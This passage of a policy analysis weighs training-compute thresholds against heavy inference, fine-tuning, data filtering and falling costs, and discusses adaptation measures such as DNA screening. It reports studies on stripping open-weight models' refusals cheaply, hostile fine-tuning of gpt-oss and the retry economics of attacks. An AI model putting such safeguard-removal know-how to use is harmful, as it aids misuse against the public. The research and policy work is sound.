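| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
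| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in the two programming tests were small partly because the researchers started with large budgets and less than doubled them. HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau, since using 600 times more tokens improved scores almost not at all. On short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. The point at which more tokens stop helping therefore changes as models improve.

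A large token budget still can't turn a weak model into a strong one. On the 32-step attack, AISI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 up to 100 million tokens, and it stalled at step 11. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average with the same limit, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge of cybersecurity than to the ability to stay coherent and recover from setbacks over a long operation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that models can't do some tasks at any inference budget until a developer does more reinforcement learning, largely because that training teaches them to use long outputs well.

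Average performance matters less to an attacker who can try again. If K3's one success in ten attempts reflects its true rate and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. AISI's runs of the same length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, so twenty at those prices would cost between $900 and $1,700. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt may alert the victim. Retrying helps more with work that an attacker can do offline, such as finding flaws in a copy of the software.

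### The effect on stolen and open weights

A stolen model is less useful for serving many people if each answer takes a lot of computing. Ord notes that a thief avoids the cost of training but still pays for every answer. If frontier performance takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Open-weight models lose some of their appeal for the same reason. But Ord adds that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to make a biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one, so more models become good enough for that purpose.

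One machine with eight B300s produces about 152 million tokens a day at the speed Openzeka measured with 64 users. That is enough for 152,000 ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens each, or about 15 answers of ten million tokens each. Nobody could run a popular service on 15 answers a day, but that many attempts would be plenty for a criminal group looking for one working exploit.

Cheaper inference hardware weakens the limit on mass use. If the price of such machines falls tenfold, the same money buys 150 of these long answers a day instead of 15. A state with 500 of today's machines could already produce about 7,600 a day. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

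The same fall in price makes misuse on a few tasks easier. A group with a fixed budget could use ten times more compute on each attempt. At the corrected exchange rate, this has about the same effect as seven times more training compute, as long as the gains haven't leveled off. Weights that were too weak to be dangerous when they leaked could become dangerous this way without anyone changing them.

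### Testing with large budgets

The obvious fix is to test models with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score, and AISI already tests frontier models at several compute budgets. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice also requires developers to take inference compute into account.

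These tests are affordable for now. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, at $10 per run, cost about $3,600, far less than training a frontier model. Tasks that take a billion tokens would cost about $200 per run at the same price per token, and evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI is therefore trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already failed. A sensible attacker would choose the budget where it is lowest, though a rich one might spend more.

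Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. Such tests are most useful for closed models. A customer could still link many calls together, but the provider would see them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cap the reasoning budget, so testers have to guess how much anyone will ever spend. Even a careful guess will go out of date as inference gets cheaper.

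Regulators also need to be able to act on a bad result. Ord notes that the EU could respond by classifying the model as a systemic risk, whereas California's law gives regulators no such option. The training-only regime would need a new rule that lets the authorities keep a model's weights private after a legal training run.

### Lowering the training threshold

Ord also suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to use heavy inference. The rules would cover these models from about 10^24 FLOP, alongside the general threshold of 10^26. That margin is sensible because, at the measured exchange rates, making up for a hundredfold difference in training takes roughly 200 to 600 times more inference, which is quite feasible for a few important tasks.

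Leading developers now train almost all their models to reason at length, so the exception would cover nearly everything and the threshold would in practice be 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos thought in early 2025 that regulators could cope with a limit that low, since fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above it. But someone else can add reasoning training to a model that its developer published without it. Ord himself also worries that a second threshold would blur the clear line that makes compute rules easy to apply.

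Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request. When it uses 10^15 FLOP instead, they count it as a 10^26 FLOP model. (They call the increase in compute per request three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) The regulator would have to know how much compute each request uses, which is impossible for models on private machines. They also concede that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and programming, where inference can replace so much training that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models.

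The limit in an outright ban on large training runs has to be set before the models can be tested, so it must allow in advance for the capability that inference can add. If governments believe that models trained with 10^26 FLOP are dangerous in ordinary use, and that heavy inference can make up for a hundredfold difference in training compute, they have to stop training at 10^24 FLOP. Clusters far too small for satellites to detect reliably can exceed that limit.

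## Changing a model after its release

Heavy inference gets more out of a model without altering it, but someone who holds the weights can also alter the model or the software around it. Removing safeguards makes a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning on material from one field can add skill in that field. Tools and scaffolding, such as a web browser or a program that splits a job into steps, let a model do more without further training.

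| Change | One-time compute | Extra inference per task |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | About 2 × 10^20 FLOP or less for a 70-billion-parameter model | None |
| Adding skill by fine-tuning | Typically under 1% of the original training compute; a quarter or more for a well-funded attacker | Usually none |
| Adding tools and scaffolding | None | Up to about 100 times |

### Removing safeguards

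Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly in the last stages of training. Those stages change how the model responds but leave most of its knowledge in place, so a little more training can undo their effect. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, cites a case in which fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1%. At $1.80 per H100-hour, $200 pays for 111 hours, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP at half the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Oversight under the MIRI draft agreement starts at fifty times that much compute.

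The article also reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, which sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Each test allowed only one attempt, so the ordinary models would probably do worse against a persistent user.

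*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the compliance score above 0.74, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially trained to keep their safeguards.

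Removing a model's safeguards can damage the model, and *Guardrails Under Test* says that removal gets harder as models grow. People have nevertheless removed them from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. In July, it was not publicly known whether the newest and largest open models resist removal better. Kimi K3 may have less to remove, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American test.

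Developers of closed models also run separate filters on requests and answers. Ansari points out that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, but such filters can survive it because they are part of the platform. People who run their own copy can leave the filters out.

### Why an adapter needs so little hardware

Fine-tuning every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.12 TB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. Training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, avoids most of this because the original weights stay fixed.

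The saving comes from the shape of the adapter's matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67 million weights. The adapter changes it by adding the product of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. Together they contain 262,144 weights, or 0.4% of the original number. This restricts the kinds of change the adapter can make, but these are often enough to adjust a finished model.

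If every matrix in the model gets an adapter of this relative size, the adapters add about 270 million weights. Training them takes 4.4 GB of memory at 16 bytes each. The original weights don't change, so they can stay in 4-bit form and take up 35 GB. The total of about 40 GB fits on one 80 GB chip, with room for intermediate results.

Training only an adapter saves much less arithmetic than memory. Each token still passes forwards and backwards through the whole model. Training skips only the calculation of corrections to the original weights, which reduces the arithmetic from 6 FLOP per parameter and token to about 4. Training on ten million tokens then takes 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one H100. The finished adapter is a file of roughly half a gigabyte, so people who already have the model can exchange adapters easily.

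### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. At $1.80 an hour, $1 million buys about 560,000 H100-hours, more than a quarter of what the original training used.

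The researchers used reinforcement learning to make three kinds of modified model. They rewarded the first for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and work through specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges in which the player must break into a system or decode something to find hidden text.

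The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model refused and scored zero, while the modified model beat the human expert baseline of 20%. The modified model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3 did better than the modified model on three of the four internal biology tests and one point worse on the other. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average.

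The training hardly improved the model's hacking ability. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model tested scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability to unlock. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in its general training.

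OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues found that other open models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests.

This is good evidence that a large fine-tuning budget did not lift one well-trained model far above its starting point, but it is weaker evidence about the worst case. The training sets were fairly small, the hacking set had no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and nobody tried putting back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging a release that it wanted to make. The comparison with o3 was reassuring in 2025 because o3 itself fell below the "High" level. A model that starts well above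 that level would be dangerous once its refusals were removed, even if fine-tuning gave it no new skills.

Less thoroughly trained models have more room to improve. In DeepSeek's experiment, for instance, distillation, a form of fine-tuning, greatly improved mathematical skill.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. Most developers report the behavior of the unmodified model, the version a determined attacker is least likely to use.

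### Gains from tools and scaffolding

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared enhancements by how many times as much training compute a model without the enhancement would need to match the improved one. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP and given a tool does as well as one without it trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

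| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Turning the model into an agent that delegates and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning it to use a web browser | Over 13 on factual questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
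| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning it on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The fourth row comes from Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. With its tools, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much compute to train. Toolformer was still not the better model overall, because a calculator helps with sums but not essays, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything. Davidson and colleagues make the same point, and they have little confidence in any single figure because they took the results from other people's experiments.

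The figures are also from 2023, and developers have since built many of these gains into the models they release. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to reason at length and use a browser. When Wallace and colleagues tried further ways to improve its hacking skills, including scaffolding that chose among several next steps, none raised its score by more than four percentage points. But their scaffolding was fairly basic, and they note that more elaborate versions, which divide the work among several copies of a model, have helped in other studies.

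Multiplying a 2026 model's training compute by 10 or 20 to allow for tools would therefore overstate what the tools add. But published weights stay in circulation while people keep inventing tools, and an inspector can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures that start below the level of capability that regulators consider dangerous. The training-only regime would have to create this buffer by lowering its limit on training compute, in addition to the allowance for heavy inference.

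### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to publish weights that are hard to misuse even after someone modifies them. One approach is to keep the model from ever learning dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker who removes its refusals can get little dangerous information from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched the text for terms connected with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict filter used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not hurt the models' general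 abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By the usual approximation, that much fine-tuning takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model.

A model trained on filtered data can still use a document that it never saw in training. When the researchers put a relevant paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. None of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

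O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a document could read it without the model's help, which is true of a single paper. But Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with expert knowledge is also better at finding and using the right documents, as human experts are, though they know of no direct test in large models. They also think filtering is hard to apply to hacking, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps with what defenders need.

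Filtering training data may need to be thorough to work at all. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

### Training weights to resist change

The other approach is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. Developers of such methods often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best safeguards of this kind last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general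 knowledge and fluency.

Newer work starts earlier, during pre-training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out individual tokens or whole documents is more robust than making a finished model unlearn a subject, by up to ten times in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.

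An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, which is encouraging, but fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens takes only about half a minute of computation on one H100.

Tests from October 2026 make filtering look weaker than it did in 2025. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, leaving out viral ones. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, and more so in larger models. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, took 14 to 24 × 10^18 FLOP, at most about 0.4% of its training compute. This costs $47 to $79 on rented H100s.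 They also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models again and found that the filtered model's apparent advantage could disappear or reverse, depending on the attack conditions. After 293 updates in one comparison, the filtered model correctly answered 69.3% of the questions used in the fine-tuning, against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. On questions that neither had seen, the filtered model was still behind, with 54% against 60%. These were short runs with one pair of models, but they show that a model that lacks knowledge at release won't necessarily be slow to learn it.

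An attacker may face obstacles beyond the low cost of computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker already has suitable text to train on and knows how to fine-tune a model, which is not true of some groups. Filtering might stop a novice who has only a downloaded model and a vague plan, but it would hardly delay a state laboratory. A government that licenses training runs could reasonably make filtering a condition of the license, since the developer has to do it during training anyway, but filtering alone would not make the resulting model safe to publish.

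### How the law counts a modification

The EU and California both count later training, but in different ways. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve a model before deployment, including compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person or company that later modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

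California's SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning toward a model's training compute, so a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP crosses the state's threshold if its developer fine-tunes it with another 10^25. Developers therefore can't avoid the law by calling the last part of a large training run a modification.

Both rules target changes that resemble training a new model. Suppose someone downloads a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed can do this in about two weeks, for around $10,000 in rent. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, that much compute is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, more than fifty times the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

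The fine-tuning uses a thousandth of the original compute. The European threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 330 times what the fine-tuning uses. The Californian method adds the fine-tuning to the original compute, for a total of 1.001 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. The fine-tuning therefore triggers neither rule, whether it taught the model to read invoices or removed all its safeguards. Even the MIRI draft agreement's ban on further training would not apply, because the fine-tuning uses only a tenth of the compute needed to trigger it.

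Pistillo and Villalobos propose a stricter threshold for the United States, at 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that a model needs about 14.4% more training compute for a statistically detectable improvement in its general ability to predict text. Their threshold is a sensible way to find disguised retraining, and unlike the European one, it would count several rounds of fine-tuning together. But in the example it would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still 150 times too high. General text prediction is also a poor measure of whether a model has improved only in virology or has stopped refusing requests.

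Regulators could not solve this by lowering the fraction to a thousandth or less, because the limit would then cover a great many harmless modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Someone has to test a modified model to tell whether the modification is harmful. A regulator can do that when the modifier publishes the model or sells access to it, but has no opportunity to when the model stays on a private machine.

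## How much time control of training buys

People can get around a training threshold right away through theft, publication, heavy inference or fine-tuning. Even if nobody did, the threshold would weaken over time, because developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given standard. Controlling training therefore delays the spread of a capability but does not prevent it. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and how people use it.

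### The falling compute requirement

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, from better methods or better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind, estimates it at about sixfold a year.

A single benchmark can't show such a trend for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore gave each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They fitted these numbers to real scores, assuming that a model's score follows an S-curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. This put about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on one scale. With estimates of training compute, they could distinguish gains due to larger training runs from those due to better software.

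The delay follows from the yearly rate:

- years until a capability falls below a threshold = log(compute needed now / threshold) / log(yearly factor)

If the training compute needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after log 10 / log 6, or 1.29 years, in about March 2028. From then on, anyone with roughly $7 million to rent chips could train a model with that capability without exceeding the threshold.

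Other estimates give quite different answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects several of them:

| Yearly fall in training compute | Basis | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Experiments with very small models | 34 months | 69 months |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, pre-training only | 25 months | 50 months |
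| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' main method | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10-fold | Ho's own best guess, including post-training | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20-fold | An alternative method in the sixfold study | 9 months | 18 months |

Ho guesses 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, which gives a delay of 7 to 40 months. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more compute-efficient vary widely, partly because developers publish little about their compute. Some estimates come from fitting a trend line to a handful of models, so one wasteful training run can distort them. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves 5^12-fold, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

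Tenfold a year also seems too fast for the known inventions to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and are almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between them. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. Estimates of progress usually leave out the compute used to train those stronger models. A training threshold leaves it out too, so the faster estimates are the relevant ones here.

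Some inventions also help large runs more than small ones. In the small-model experiments, replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If other gains behave this way, people training below a threshold benefit less than the leaders, and the threshold stays effective for longer than the table suggests. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below 10^25.

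At least one capability has spread much faster than sixfold annual progress would predict. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index in under seven months with about 1/86 of the estimated compute. At the sixfold rate, that should have taken two and a half years. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, and K2.5 may have benefited from distillation, but in either case a regulator would have had less time than expected. Fifteen months is a reasonable central estimate of the delay, but the actual delay could be much shorter.

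### The falling cost of use

Using a given capability gets cheaper even faster than training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

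Ruiloba Portilla's median of 73-fold a year is for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The two estimates differ partly because prices fall fastest for new capabilities. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this happens because a developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. An analysis that mostly covers recently reached scores will therefore give a high estimate.

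The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the score levels with the most precisely fitted trends, his estimate jumped to 32,000-fold. A single level, whose trend started with OpenAI's very expensive o1, caused the jump, and leaving it out gave 27-fold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. The drop was steepest for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, at 31-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. To separate technical progress from changes in profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep margins thin. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. People who run published models on their own machines don't pay a provider's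 margin, so their costs probably fall more slowly than the headline prices.

The average price customers pay is a different measure, because it depends on which models they choose. Fortune (2026) reported that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in late summer, 41% less than in March, while frontier models' share of their usage shrank.

Cheaper inference also shortens the delay that a training threshold creates. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a user with a fixed budget can afford nearly that many tokens after one year. Someone who needs only a few good answers can afford them now, so the threshold may cause no delay at all on tasks where extra inference keeps helping.

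### The access effect and the performance effect

When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given capability, and each developer can train a better model for the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Together, they let smaller developers reach capabilities the leaders already had, while the leaders advance to new ones.

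Suppose that a leading developer can spend $70 million on a training run, a smaller company $7 million and a group of enthusiasts $70,000. Assume that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year and that computing per dollar doubles every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips. After 13 months, the smaller company can afford a capability that only the leader can afford today. The enthusiasts can afford it after a little over three years, when the leader's $70 million buys what would cost $70 billion today.

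Leaders have also kept raising their spending. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the top score would rise about 18 points in the 15 months that a tenfold threshold provides, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and o1.

Dangerous general-purpose capabilities will therefore usually appear first in the leaders' models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that leading developers have a duty to look for these capabilities, and that governments should require developers to test thoroughly and share what they find. Without such tests, a developer may learn of a dangerous capability only after the public has access to it. A warning is also more useful if it comes when the developer discovers the capability, because months can pass between the end of training and release.

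Specialized biological models are an important exception to this argument. Pilz and colleagues report that an early version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold, so controlling large training runs does not delay tools of this kind.

The performance effect also depends on the leaders being allowed to keep training stronger models. A licensing system lets them do this and use the models for defense. A ban on all large runs prevents those models, as intended, but it also holds law-abiding leaders at a fixed level of compute while everyone else catches up.

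### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. A government can watch the most advanced developers by monitoring the largest clusters, but to contain a fixed capability it must control ever smaller clusters. She compares containment to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

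A regulator who lowered a threshold of 10^25 FLOP sixfold every year would reach 10^22 FLOP in under four years. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in about a week.

She would still delay the spread of dangerous models by keeping them private for a time, and she wants better forecasts of their abilities so preparation can start earlier. But she rejects indefinite containment as invasive and ineffective. She would instead use the delay to make society harder to harm.

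Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe where such measures can act. They take the spread of a capability as given and look at what has to happen afterwards for it to do damage. Someone uses the model, the attack succeeds, and the success leads to wider losses. Society can intervene at each step:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, for example by restricting materials or punishing offenders.
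- Defense makes the attack less likely to succeed. A company threatened by AI-written phishing emails can train its staff and limit how many of them can open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the losses after a successful attack. An electricity company can keep spare equipment and a plan for rapid repairs.

Heim co-wrote this paper, the one on compute efficiency, and the earlier defense of training thresholds. He evidently sees thresholds and adaptation as complements.

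### Early access for software defenders

The clearest recent example of an adaptation buffer is in hacking. Defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone.

They used the time to find thousands of vulnerabilities, and Mantell and Stewart reported in July that public disclosures of software flaws had spiked. In October Stewart cited Epoch AI data showing that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5's release in June. That is encouraging, but GLM-5.3 had been available only briefly by then, so the data provide little evidence about its effects.

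Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it, because someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may spend years running equipment that it can't easily update. Toner recommends a large program to help operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, but concedes that this may be extremely difficult. Five months is enough for a software company to repair its main products, but far too short for infrastructure operators to make those changes.

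Anthropic's decision to withhold the model created most of this buffer. A training threshold would have added time only if it had stopped Zhipu from training GLM-5.3. The delay that matters is the shortest one available to an attacker, and two are shorter than 15 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, and those that fit on a gaming card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

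### Screening of DNA orders

A would-be attacker with a pathogen's genetic sequence still needs physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialized companies or make on a benchtop machine. Suppliers can check customers' identities and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Such screening is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, and it works whichever AI model the attacker consulted.

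Screening was voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports that a new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers that screen. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects it to make misuse harder but criticizes its exemption for sequences shorter than 50 base pairs. It also exempts machines already in use, and the standards agency NIST has to implement it without a matching budget.

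Private buyers are the largest gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover them and notes that legislative text already exists. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

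Full coverage will take years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Governments had early enough warning but acted on it slowly. Toner cites OpenAI's early 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The American policy came about 20 months after that statement and will take full effect about 32 months after it. If the compute needed to train such a model falls sixfold a year, it falls about 20-fold in 20 months and 120-fold in 32. At that rate, if a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, it will need only about 4 × 10^23 by the start of 2030, the target year for Sentinel Bio's goals.

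A 15-month delay is therefore long enough to carry out an existing plan, as the 340-day schedule shows, but too short for a government that starts drafting one when the warning arrives. A tenfold threshold would last almost until 2030 only under the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress in the table, 2.2-fold a year.

### Harms without an adequate defense

The main objection to relying on adaptation is that some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to stop, however long defenders have to prepare. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example from biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defense can also be intrusive, for example if protecting people from AI-written manipulation requires monitoring their private messages.

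Toner responds that defenders can restrict materials, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks and develop vaccines that work against many strains, so they don't have to win a contest between models. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes on the DNA policy, similarly wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

This is a good answer for attacks that need scarce materials or leave time to respond, but Toner says that catastrophic attacks may still happen if AI advances very fast. She also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because society has little experience of adapting to anything similar.

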